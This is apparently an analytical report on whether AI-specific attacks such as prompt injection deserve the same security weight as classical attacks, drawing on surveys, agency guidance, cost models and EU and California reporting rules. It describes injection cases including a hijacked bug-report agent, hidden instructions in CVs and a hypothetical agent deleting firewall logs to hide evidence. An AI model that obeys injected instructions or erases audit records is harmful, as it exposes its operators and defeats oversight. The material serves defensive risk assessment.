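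The repair times measure different things. Verizon's 43 days is how long organisations took to fix a known flaw in their own systems, while the four months for EchoLeak is how long Microsoft took, after learning of the flaw, to fix a service it runs. Microsoft could protect every customer at once, whereas a company that runs its own software may leave a patch uninstalled for months. But the fix closed only one route of attack, because Copilot's model still receives instructions and data through the same channel.

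Losses per incident are hard to compare too. IBM's average loss is $5.89 million for prompt injection, about 18% above its average for all breaches, and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. Neither figure shows that the AI-specific step made the breach more expensive, because large companies may be more likely to run AI applications and may also lose more in any breach. The samples must be small, since 21% of 602 organisations is about 126, and prompt injection affected only some of those. The survey also included only organisations that had suffered a breach, so it would miss the many injections that a model ignored.

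Even for classical attacks, estimates depend heavily on whose cases researchers count. Ransomware, malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until they pay, is hard to overlook, yet it appears in 48% of Verizon's breaches, 39% of the cases in IBM's survey and 13% of Mandiant's investigations. The reports also measure detection time differently. IBM's average of 247 days includes the time to contain a breach, while Mandiant's 14 days covers only the time until somebody discovers the attacker. Comparing a classical figure from one report with an AI-specific figure from another could therefore produce a difference that has nothing to do with AI.

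Raw totals also don't account for how many systems attackers could have targeted. The share of organisations IBM studied that reported an attack on AI rose from 13% to 21% in a year. Verizon found that the share of employees who regularly used AI on company devices rose from 15% to 45% over a similar period. These figures can't be combined into an attack rate, because they cover different groups and an employee using a chatbot is not equivalent to a company running an agent. But if the number of AI systems grew as quickly as their use, the risk to each system may have fallen even as reported attacks increased. Classical attackers have far more computers to target, so the much larger totals for classical attacks don't show whether a company's email agent is safer than its web server.

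## Should they get the same consideration as classical attacks?

Giving AI-specific attacks "the same consideration" as classical attacks could mean including them in the same risk assessment, giving them an equal share of the security budget, or assuming that they already do as much harm. Evidence for one of these doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, a company could list AI-specific attacks in its risk assessment, next to phishing and unpatched software, and still decide to spend almost nothing on them.

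| Reading | What a company would do | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A place in every risk assessment | Check each system for ways to attack its model, and estimate the damage | The attacks are possible and some systems are exposed |
| The same share of the budget | Spend as much on AI-specific attacks as on classical ones | At equal spending, an extra dollar would prevent the same loss in either area |
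| An equal estimate of present harm | Assume that both kinds of attack do similar damage today | Similar recorded incidents and losses |

The first reading has the most support. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries advise organisations to include the risks of agents in their existing security planning. Sceptics such as Raff and colleagues can also accept it, since they want companies to plan for long-term robustness.

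Hardly anyone argues for spending as much on defenses against AI-specific attacks as on defenses against classical ones. OWASP ranks prompt injection first, but only among risks to applications that use language models, so its ranking is not a reason to move money away from patching or password security.

*How Real Is the Threat of Adversarial AI to Cybersecurity?* (Davies, 2025) comes closest to the third reading. Davies cites a 2024 survey in which 77% of organisations had suffered an "AI-related security breach" in the past year, but doesn't name the survey or define the term. IBM's later study put the figure at just over 20%, even among organisations that had suffered a breach. Some of Davies's examples involve no attacker, such as an Air Canada chatbot that misquoted a fare. In another example, people persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to offer a new Chevrolet for $1, but Davies doesn't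 report that anyone got the car at that price.

### Few recorded cases may reflect poor detection

Mink and colleagues argued that published reports probably undercount attacks on models, and there are technical reasons to believe this. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that a defender who sees a strange result may not know whether someone is attacking the model or it has met an unfamiliar input, because models also make mistakes in normal use. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. In principle, anyone with a reliable detector could use it to build a model that resists these attacks, which researchers have been trying to do for years.

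Agents can make detection harder still. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent can change contracts and approve payments. If an attacker misuses the agent, the records look like a trusted agent doing its normal work, so the company takes longer to notice.

However, people could defend any imagined threat by saying that nobody can see it, so the argument needs a limit on how many attacks could plausibly have gone unnoticed. Suppose eight successful AI-specific attacks are on record, which is a generous count. If victims notice only one in 100, the true number would be 800. Verizon's contributors recorded more than 22,000 breaches in one year, so victims would have to miss all but one in 2,750 AI-specific attacks for the totals to match. Classical breaches also go unnoticed, which makes the gap harder to close.

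A company will usually notice a large missing payment, even if it never learns how the thief misled its AI agent, but it may never notice that an assistant leaked a document or gave a job candidate an undeserved score. Poor detection is a good reason to include these attacks in risk assessments and to keep better records of what models do, but it doesn't show that they now do as much harm as classical attacks. Without those records, the size of the harm is unknown.

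### The flaws may have no patch

Programmers can usually fix the code behind an ordinary bug, but retraining a model doesn't guarantee that it will resist a differently worded attack.

Some theoretical results suggest that this problem will last. Vassilev and colleagues cite one result that if a model has any chance, however small, of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore leaves the model open to attack. In June 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a proof that applies the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. NIST said its proof supported a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems.

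These results limit what developers can guarantee, but they reveal little about the resources an attack requires. A prompt may exist that no attacker can find with reasonable effort. Vassilev and colleagues similarly defend testing because it can block enough routes that an attack is no longer worth carrying out.

The best reply to the no-patch argument is that companies can limit the harm without repairing the model. David C recommends using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. A dishonest employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence. The agent needs to change some files to do its job, but it doesn't need access to those logs, so the company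 could use ordinary software to block that access.

Criminals have deceived employees for decades, and phishing still works because human error, like prompt injection, has no patch. Companies respond with training, spending limits and second signatures, and accept that some employees will make mistakes. The lack of a patch is therefore a reason to treat prompt injection as a permanent risk and assess it regularly. How much to spend on it depends on how much damage an attack could still do after a company has restricted its agents.

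### Agents are gaining authority

As companies give agents more access, a successful attack can do more damage, even if models become no easier to mislead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where a mistake could do far more damage than one made when summarising an email.

Authority can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. In the purchasing agent example, the company checks the agent's permissions only at installation, but other agents later start to rely on its decisions. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses gains access to contracts and payments that nobody would have given to the tool itself.

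But deployers can withhold this authority. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and to consider whether a simpler method would do. A company that follows this advice has much less to lose, and the argument doesn't apply to a company that uses no agents.

Whether companies will hold back is less clear. The agencies that give this advice also report, in the same document, that agents already support critical work, so some organisations have evidently decided that the benefits are worth the risk. The company that grants the access also may not bear the whole loss. For example, Cline decided what its bug-report agent could do, but its users received the unwanted software.

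This argument supports a risk assessment for every agent, repeated whenever its permissions change. It can also justify a large budget at an organisation whose agents make payments or control equipment, but not at a company that uses a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours.

### Attackers' costs and rewards are changing

Security engineers have long tried to make attacks take more work than they are worth. Evtimov and colleagues, who trace this idea of a "work factor" to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, applied it after examining machine-learning systems that had millions of users and to which they had full access. They concluded that the adversarial examples researchers usually studied were "not a significant concern" for real systems, and that cruder attacks were more likely. Attackers might need expensive equipment to project a false object onto a road, for example. Even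 with detailed knowledge of a system, attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt.

That was in 2020, when the main targets were classifiers. Injecting a prompt into an agent may need only a well-written email. Sellers now advertise tools that do some of the work, and agents can reach more valuable things. To see how this might affect a criminal's choice, take the expected profit from one attempt:

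profit = (chance of success) × (value of success) − (cost).

Suppose a phishing campaign costs $100 and has a 3% chance of gaining $10,000. Its expected profit is $200. A prompt injection costs $50 and has a 1% chance of gaining the same amount, for an expected profit of $50, so the criminal prefers phishing. If agents gain enough authority to make a successful injection worth $30,000, its expected profit rises to $250 and the criminal prefers injection. The same happens if better training reduces the success rate of phishing to 1%, because its expected profit then falls to zero. These numbers are invented, but attackers could change methods for either reason even if models become no easier to fool. Raff and colleagues expected a similar shift as companies improved their ordinary security.

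However, forecasts of such a change have a poor record. Gartner's prediction for 2022 was almost certainly wrong as worded, and in 2026 Google found that attackers on the public web were still not using the more advanced methods researchers had published. AI may also make classical attacks easier, since criminals can use tools like CodeWall's agent against any website, and the newest models are much harder to mislead than earlier ones. Nobody knows whether AI-specific or classical attacks will become easier faster.

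A company can respond to this uncertainty by reviewing its assessment every few months, which costs little. Spending as much to defend against AI-specific attacks as against classical ones would mean relying on an uncertain forecast.

### One attack may combine both kinds of step

The Cline attack probably began with prompt injection and continued with classical steps. Attacks can also go in the other order, starting in the hardware or software that runs a model. The IEEE Computer Society's *AdvML* (2025) summarises an article by Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti that describes such attacks. An attacker who can flip chosen bits in a computer's memory can add a backdoor to a model after its owner has installed it. Flaws in the software libraries that run models can also let an attacker crash an application or evade its model.

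Ordinary program code can create weaknesses even when each model works well. Evtimov and colleagues found that many of the vulnerabilities in the systems they examined came from how this code combined the results of several models. For instance, if the first model failed to reject an invalid input, the next one had to process an input it was not built to handle. Making each model more accurate did not fix these errors.

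A security team that looks only at models or only at classical flaws could miss such an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners agree, writing that the distinction between AI and other security risks "increasingly disappears".

One reply is that classical controls may then be enough. If an attack needs every one of its steps, a defender can stop it by blocking whichever is easiest to block. Suppose an injection misleads a model half the time, the agent then has access to the right file 80% of the time, and the data gets out of the company 90% of the time. The attack succeeds in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%, of attempts. If the company restricts outgoing connections so that the data gets out only 10% of the time, the rate falls to 4%, even though the model is just as easy to mislead.

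This doesn't work for attacks without a useful classical step. A candidate who hides instructions in a CV needs only a good score. A competitor who trains a model on the answers from another company's model gets them through the normal service, and a phisher who blurs a logo only wants the classifier to miss it. For these attacks, the company that runs the model has to improve it, check its decisions or limit who can use it.

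Mixed attacks are a good reason to assess both kinds of weakness together. They also make equal budgets harder to apply, because restricting outgoing connections protects against both ordinary malware and prompt injection, and a company could count the cost in either budget.

### What the history of SQL injection can show

SQL injection is the usual example of a warning that people took too lightly. The hacker magazine *Phrack* published an early public description in December 1998. Intruders used the method to break into the payment processor CardSystems in 2004. In 2008, automated attacks used it to plant malicious code on hundreds of thousands of web pages. The following year, US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez and others with using it to help steal more than 130 million card numbers from companies including Heartland Payment Systems. Mass exploitation therefore began about ten years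 after publication, though there were serious breaches earlier.

David C points out that when SQL injection attacks peaked, around 2010, few of the websites that depended on SQL databases were protected against them. Someone who had judged the threat by its recorded victims in 2001 would have badly underestimated it.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. If it followed the same timetable, mass exploitation would begin around 2032 and the attacks would peak around 2034, so the small number of victims by 2026 would be weak evidence that the threat is minor. But on that timetable, attacks using adversarial examples against image classifiers would already have peaked. More than 12 years after an experiment caused a classifier to label a school bus as an ostrich, attackers have still made little known use of such carefully calculated changes to images.

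Attacks won't necessarily all take the same time to spread, because criminals respond to opportunities. SQL injection became profitable as more websites stored card numbers and attackers automated the search for vulnerable sites. Prompt injection could spread sooner if companies quickly give agents access to money, or later if they don't.

Some feared attacks have stayed rare. In January 2018, researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws in the processors of most computers. The flaws could let one program read another program's private data, including passwords. Spectre looked especially serious because it exploited a basic technique that makes processors fast, so manufacturers could not remove it with a simple patch. Companies rushed out updates, some of which slowed computers. Years later, no large criminal campaign using Meltdown or Spectre is publicly known.

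Several things could explain the low number of known attacks in this example. The updates may have prevented attacks, a program that reads memory this way leaves little evidence in ordinary logs, and criminals had easier ways to steal passwords. The same explanations could apply to the low number of prompt injection incidents, and in both cases it is hard to tell which of them apply.

A few quiet years don't prove an attack harmless, and alarm among experts doesn't prove a wave of attacks is coming. Two examples are enough to show this, but not to show which outcome is more likely for prompt injection. Judging that would require a list of all the attacks that experts once feared, including the forgotten ones. SQL injection is a biased choice of precedent because people remember it for how damaging it became.

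The technical comparison is also imperfect. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In a later post for the centre, David C warned against that comparison because only SQL injection has a reliable remedy. However, thousands of website owners had to correct their own code to stop SQL injection, while the few companies that run the most widely used language models can update them for all their customers at once.

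### What else the money could buy

For most companies, the best reason not to spend as much on AI-specific attacks as on classical ones is that security teams have limited time and much of their ordinary work is unfinished. Organisations in Verizon's study had yet to fully fix most of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. A team that spends a month on a hypothetical attack leaves some of those flaws open for another month.

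The argument is about the next dollar, so total losses can't settle it. Suppose a breach costs a company $5 million, which is close to IBM's average. Faster patching would reduce the annual chance of a breach from 6% to 4%. The annual chance of a breach through prompt injection is 0.5%, and the company can reduce it to 0.1% by buying a product that screens text, or to 0.3% by removing permissions that its email agent doesn't need. Apart from the $5 million, these figures and the costs below are invented:

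| Option | Cost | Expected loss prevented in a year | Loss prevented per dollar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faster patching | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1.00 |
| Product that screens text for injections | $100,000 | $20,000 | $0.20 |
| Removing unneeded permissions | $2,000 | $10,000 | $5.00 |

The company should remove the permissions first, even though prompt injection is the much smaller threat. It should then spend its money on patching before considering the product. A small threat can therefore deserve immediate attention without deserving a large budget. The order could change for a bank that has up-to-date software and an AI agent that approves loans.

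Companies that sell AI security, including many that have reported prompt injections in the wild, have a commercial reason to present the choice differently. Their findings can still be accurate, but customers should check whether a warning is being used to sell them something. David C advises customers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who explain how their product reduces the risk.

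Davies treats buying special tools as a sign of readiness, and worries that only about a third of companies have deployed them. By that measure, a company would count as ready if it bought a weak filter, but not if it protected itself by removing its agent's permissions instead.

Sellers of classical security, by contrast, gain when companies keep spending on firewalls and antivirus software. Some firms sell both kinds of protection and would gain from a larger budget for either. Since all these sellers have an interest in the answer, a company needs to decide by comparing how much loss each measure would prevent in its own systems.

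### What official guidance recommends

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (Vassilev et al.) gives companies no guidance on how highly to rank these attacks. It does not recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends too much on the system and its use. It also deliberately does not cover how an organisation should decide whether to develop or use AI, given the attacks and the limits of the available defences.

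They describe AI-specific attacks separately and leave attacks on the underlying computers to existing cybersecurity guides, but they recommend combining defences from both fields to manage the risk. They also suggest designing applications on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. For example, a developer might use several language models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted material only through a tightly controlled interface.

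In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks against agents, and asked for comments by 18 December. The new focus shows where NIST expects readers to need help, but it doesn't measure how often agents are attacked.

NIST is also writing the Cyber AI Profile, a guide that extends the Cybersecurity Framework many organisations already use to manage their security. The preliminary draft covers three areas: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The first area includes both AI-specific and classical attacks on AI systems. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) records that people consulted on the project agreed the existing framework was the right starting point.

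MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its general guide to handling security incidents to cover AI incidents. The plan follows a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST is considering one part for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. It also intends to write new guidance for incidents involving agents. Participants warned that an agent could do damage faster than people could respond, and that investigators would need better records of what it did.

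The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to handle AI security within their established cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline, because AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks and so face many of the same threats. CISA (2026), one of the six agencies, repeats this advice in its announcement and recommends threat modelling, continuous monitoring and limits on agents' access.

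This is official support for including AI-specific attacks in the same risk assessment as classical ones, but the agencies do not call for equal budgets or claim that the two kinds of attack do equal harm. Their examples of attacks on agents are scenarios rather than real incidents. On one point, the agencies ask for more caution than companies usually apply to established technology. They advise companies not to trust agents with payments and confidential records, which ordinary software routinely handles.

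## What evidence would settle the question?

Under official guidance, companies should assess AI-specific attacks alongside classical ones, but each has to estimate for itself how often attackers will try and how much a successful attack would cost. Few have measured either. Decoys, audits, incident reports and logs of what agents read could supply better figures, and some of these methods have already worked on related problems.

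### Two numbers that decide the cost model

The cost model that Raff and colleagues built for a company considering a robust model shows how much depends on these two figures. As before, *A* is the accuracy of the normal model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Let *c*ₙ be the cost of an ordinary error and *c*ₐ the cost of an error that an attacker causes. The normal model's average cost per input is

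*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*.

The term with *c*ₙ covers ordinary errors, and the term with *c*ₐ covers attacks, all of which succeed. The robust model's average cost is

*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*).

It makes more ordinary errors, but it is no more likely to misjudge an attacker's input than anyone else's. The models break even when the extra ordinary errors cost as much as the attacks that the robust model stops:

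*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z* = *c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*).

Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy that the company should accept:

*z** = *p* *c*ₐ *A* / [(1 − *p*)*c*ₙ + *p* *c*ₐ].

For a model that is 95% accurate, this gives very different answers:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | The same | 0.95 points |
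| 1% | 100 times | About 48 points |
| 0.01% | 100 times | About 0.94 points |

A model that lost 48 points of accuracy would be wrong more than half the time, but attacks would cost this company so much that almost any robust model would be an improvement. If attacks are 100 times rarer, the allowable loss falls back to less than one point. The answer therefore depends on *p* and *c*ₐ.

Raff and colleagues also report that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Suppose an ordinary error costs $1 and an attack costs $100, and a robust model is half a percentage point less accurate and costs an extra $1 million to train. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model recovers that extra cost after about 1.1 million predictions. If only 0.01% of inputs are attacks, it needs about 225 million.

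Raff and colleagues did not measure *p* or *c*ₐ either. For each combination of attack type and access, they rate *p* as near zero, low or medium, and the cost of a successful evasion from low to high. They say these values come from the scenario and their own judgement. Their recommendation against robust models for most companies may well be right, but measurements could overturn it.

### The same calculation for agents

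An agent can do many kinds of damage, so a single cost per error is less useful. A company can instead estimate

expected yearly loss = exposure × success × loss.

Exposure is the number of malicious inputs the agent reads in a year, success is the share that achieve the attacker's goal despite all the company's safeguards, and loss is the average damage from each success. If an agent reads 20 malicious inputs a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $50,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year.

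If each of the three figures could be ten times too high or too low, the expected loss could be anywhere from $10 to $10 million, which is no help in setting a budget. Measuring one of them accurately would narrow the range to between $100 and $1 million.

Researchers know most about how often attacks succeed, because they can test this in a laboratory. They have measured how often attacks appear on the public web, but not in private mailboxes and code repositories. They know least about the losses attacks cause, because so few cases have been confirmed. A modest study of what arrives in company mailboxes may therefore do more to settle the question than another laboratory test of how often a model obeys injected instructions.

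### What an absence of cases can prove

Suppose a forensic firm investigates *n* breaches and finds no AI-specific attack. If a share *q* of all breaches involved one, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true share is at most about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

The rule assumes that investigators would recognise every AI-specific attack. If they would recognise only a fraction *d*, the upper bound rises to 3/(*n* × *d*):

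| Breaches investigated | Share of AI-specific attacks that investigators would recognise | Highest share of breaches consistent with finding none |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 30% |
| 22,000 | 100% | 0.014% |
| 22,000 | 1% | 1.4% |

The last two rows match the size of Verizon's latest report, but applying the rule to that report requires first checking how its contributors would have recorded an AI-specific attack.

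The number of investigations can also overstate the evidence, because a company without an agent can't suffer an attack on one. If only 100 of the 1,000 companies investigated ran agents, finding no attacks on agents would mean that such attacks make up at most 3% of breaches at companies with agents, or at most 30% if investigators would recognise only one in ten.

A forensic firm could estimate *d* by giving its investigators practice cases, some of which began with a prompt injection. If they identified the injection in two out of 20 such cases, *d* would be about 0.1. But with so few cases, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.32, so the firm would need many more. Without such a test, a sceptic can assume that *d* is close to 1 and a believer that it is close to 0.

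### Recording what an agent read

Investigators can't recognise a prompt injection if nobody kept the text sent to the model. In 2024 the security company Permiso investigated several organisations whose Amazon cloud accounts criminals had used to run language models. According to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024), none of the organisations had turned on full logging, and the standard logs left out prompts and answers, so the victims couldn't see what the criminals had been doing with the models.

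Permiso then leaked one of its own access keys on GitHub, with full logging turned on. Someone found the key within minutes and used it to run a sexual chat service, which made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days. The experiment shows how much an investigator can learn from the logged text, although stealing a key is a classical attack and Amazon may have changed its default settings since then. Missing text matters even more in a prompt injection, because the attack is carried out through the text.

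A useful log would contain the user's request, each piece of outside text and its source, the exact model version, every tool call, and any human approval. An investigator could then replay the task with and without the suspicious text. If the agent sent out a confidential file in 40 of 50 replays with a certain email and in none of 50 without it, the email was almost certainly responsible. The same test would work for forged data, even though it contains no suspicious instruction. At Cline, this test could have shown whether the thief got in through the agent that answered bug reports.

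A task can be replayed only while the old model is still available. Full logs are themselves a risk, because they may contain passwords, source code and customers' records. Deleting them after a month could reduce that risk, but IBM found that organisations took an average of 247 days to detect and contain a breach, by which time a log from the day of the attack would usually be gone.

### Decoys and planted credentials

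Defenders can also set traps. In November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published an unusually large experiment by HD Moore, its chief research officer. Between July and November, his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The prompts contained canaries, which are bait such as web addresses, passwords and keys that no legitimate system would use.

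The team put each secret into just one prompt, so any use of a secret proved that somebody had read that prompt, as Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* explains. Many AI requests pass through resellers before they reach a model. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore identified the routes that leaked by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watching which secrets were used.

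The experiment found evidence of break-ins at at least three companies that host AI models. In the worst case, attackers stole about 200 keys to Amazon accounts, tried some within hours, and then made tens of thousands of requests with them. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that none of the three hosting companies knew about the theft until Dragos told them, so a survey of those companies before then would have missed the break-ins.

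These were thefts of prompts, not attacks on models, so the results don't show how common prompt injection is. The method also can't detect a thief who reads a prompt but never tries to use the secrets in it. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* adds that the study doesn't show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

But the design would suit a study of prompt injection that measures both exposure and success. Researchers could create mailboxes for fictional employees, with the same files except for unique credentials in each, and give half the mailboxes an AI assistant. If attackers used credentials from the mailboxes that had assistants much more often, the assistants would probably be the reason, and researchers could see from the logs which email each assistant had read before the leak.

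Decoys are more likely to attract mass attacks than targeted ones. A criminal who emails thousands of addresses may well include a fictional employee, but one who has spent a month studying a particular bank will not. To catch targeted attacks, real companies would have to plant canaries in their own agents' files. Dragos recommends this and advises treating any use of a planted credential as a security incident.

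Amazon already runs a network of decoy servers called MadPot. From October to mid-November 2026, criminals' AI agents attacked these servers and accidentally revealed their instructions and notes, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. The agents looked for keys to AI services by trying default administrator passwords, exposed configuration files and known software flaws, so the attacks were AI-enabled but used classical methods. Amazon could not verify everything in the agents' notes.

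A similar decoy could test the sceptics' main argument, that attackers prefer easier methods. Researchers could set up servers that each have both an unpatched flaw and an agent that follows injected instructions, and record which one attackers use. They could then patch the flaw on half the servers. If attackers left the patched servers for other targets, the sceptics would be right for now. If they attacked the agent instead, that would suggest better patching makes AI-specific attacks more common.

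### Random audits

For classifiers, Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of predictions, whether or not a company is worried about attacks. Staff carefully check the sampled inputs and answers, and the results put an upper limit on *p*. The sample includes inputs that the model judged confidently, which the study of phishing pages had to leave out.

The cost model shows how large the sample needs to be. If a normal model is 95% accurate and a robust one is 93% accurate, the robust model is worth having when attacks make up more than about 2.1% of inputs, ignoring training costs and assuming all errors cost the same. By the rule of three, about 140 inputs with no attacks would show that *p* is below that level. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point falls to about 0.02%, and the company would need about 14,000 inputs.

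Audits are therefore cheap if attacks cost the company little, but expensive if a rare attack could ruin it. The cost also depends on how well auditors recognise attacks. An auditor can usually tell that an answer is wrong, but often can't tell whether someone caused the error deliberately. If auditors recognise only half of all attacks, the company has to audit twice as many inputs.

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation customer who appears to live in France but sends requests in many language pairs, none including French. Each request looks normal, but together they could mean the customer is copying the model. To detect such attacks, auditors would have to sample whole accounts as well as single predictions.

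### What providers, insurers and databases could add

The companies that run the most popular assistants could measure exposure on a larger scale than any outside researcher could. They would have to publish counts of both the attacks and all the messages the assistants read, which Google did not do for its web scan. Reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the messages that the provider's filters let through, because a count of blocked messages covers only what the filter recognises. The classifier that Choi and colleagues tested missed all 108 of their forged-data attacks.

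Providers could also measure how much loss a defence prevents by choosing at random which customers get a new safeguard first, then comparing confirmed losses between the two groups before giving it to everyone. The groups would have to be large. If one customer in 10,000 suffers a loss each year and the safeguard prevents 80% of losses, a year's trial with 10,000 customers in each group would be expected to show about one loss against 0.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million in each, the figures would be about 100 and 20. Unlike a count of attacks, such a trial would directly help a company decide how to spend its next dollar.

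Insurers have an advantage in measuring losses because they check claims before paying and know how many customers they cover. But they don't see losses that are too small to claim or that a policy excludes. They would also have to record how the attacker got in, because recording only whether AI was involved would group cloned voices, badly configured servers and prompt injection together.

Public databases can help researchers find cases, but a list of cases doesn't show what share of AI systems are attacked, and it may contain few real attacks. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*, for instance, collected 93 threats, 55 from research papers, 26 from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and only 12 from the AI Incident Database. The paper describes the ATLAS cases as real-world incidents, though ATLAS also includes researchers' demonstrations. This total therefore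 shows the variety of possible attacks, not how often they happen. Databases would be more useful if each entry recorded whether the attacker was malicious, whether the attack needed its AI-specific step, and who had confirmed the harm.

### What the law requires companies to report

Voluntary reports tend to leave out embarrassing cases, so legal duties could improve the figures. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed a law called SB 53 that September. The main duties in the EU's AI Act and SB 53 are:

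| Duty | Who has to report | From when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | In practice, probably December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | August 2025 |
| SB 53, as passed | Developers of the most capable models | January 2026 |

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident once it finds that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) reproduces the wording. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* lists the kinds of harm that count:

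- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so companies will probably start reporting when the rules that determine which systems are high-risk take effect. Those rules are in a different part of the Act, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law known as the Omnibus. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Many existing systems may stay outside the rules even then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a system for a listed use that was on the market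 before December 2027 comes under them only if someone substantially modifies it later, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Draft guidance from the European Commission treats a misclassification or a large drop in accuracy as a possible incident, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A successful evasion could therefore count, but only if serious harm followed. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* adds that a breach of fundamental rights would have to be large-scale. One candidate winning an interview with a hidden line in a CV would almost certainly fall below that threshold, even though recruitment is a high-risk use. Ordinary office assistants and coding tools aren't among the high-risk uses listed above, so Article 73 would probably not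 cover cases like EchoLeak and Cline.

Small losses spread over many victims could also be missed. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes one system and one event. The paper is mainly about AI systems that affect each other, but the objection also applies to fraud. If a website tricked 10,000 agents into paying $3 each, the thief would collect $30,000 without causing any victim a serious loss.

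Article 55 already applies and doesn't depend on how customers use a model. It requires providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice accept more exact deadlines, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

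The code also requires information that most breach statistics lack. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report must include the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. From this, the AI Office could tell an attack on a model from an attack that used one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face under the Act, and notes that the company did tell the AI Office. But that incident was an AI-enabled attack, so a simple total of reports would be a poor measure of AI-specific ones. Researchers would also need the AI Office to publish its figures.

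SB 53 will probably capture even fewer of these attacks. As passed, it gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a prompt injection that only stole a company's files would not normally qualify.

None of these laws will produce a count of ordinary AI-specific attacks, but they could reveal a few very harmful ones, which would help to estimate *c*ₐ. Providers can report only the attacks they notice, so a lack of reports would need the same correction for *d* as a lack of cases in forensic investigations.

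### Results that should change minds

Both sides could agree in advance on what evidence would count against them. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but setting them before the results are known makes the results harder to explain away.

A sceptic should give AI-specific attacks much more weight if any of these happened within two years:

- Investigators with full logs found that at least 1% of breaches at organisations with agents had depended on an attack on a model.
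- Attackers chose the agent in at least a fifth of break-ins at decoys that also had an easy classical flaw.
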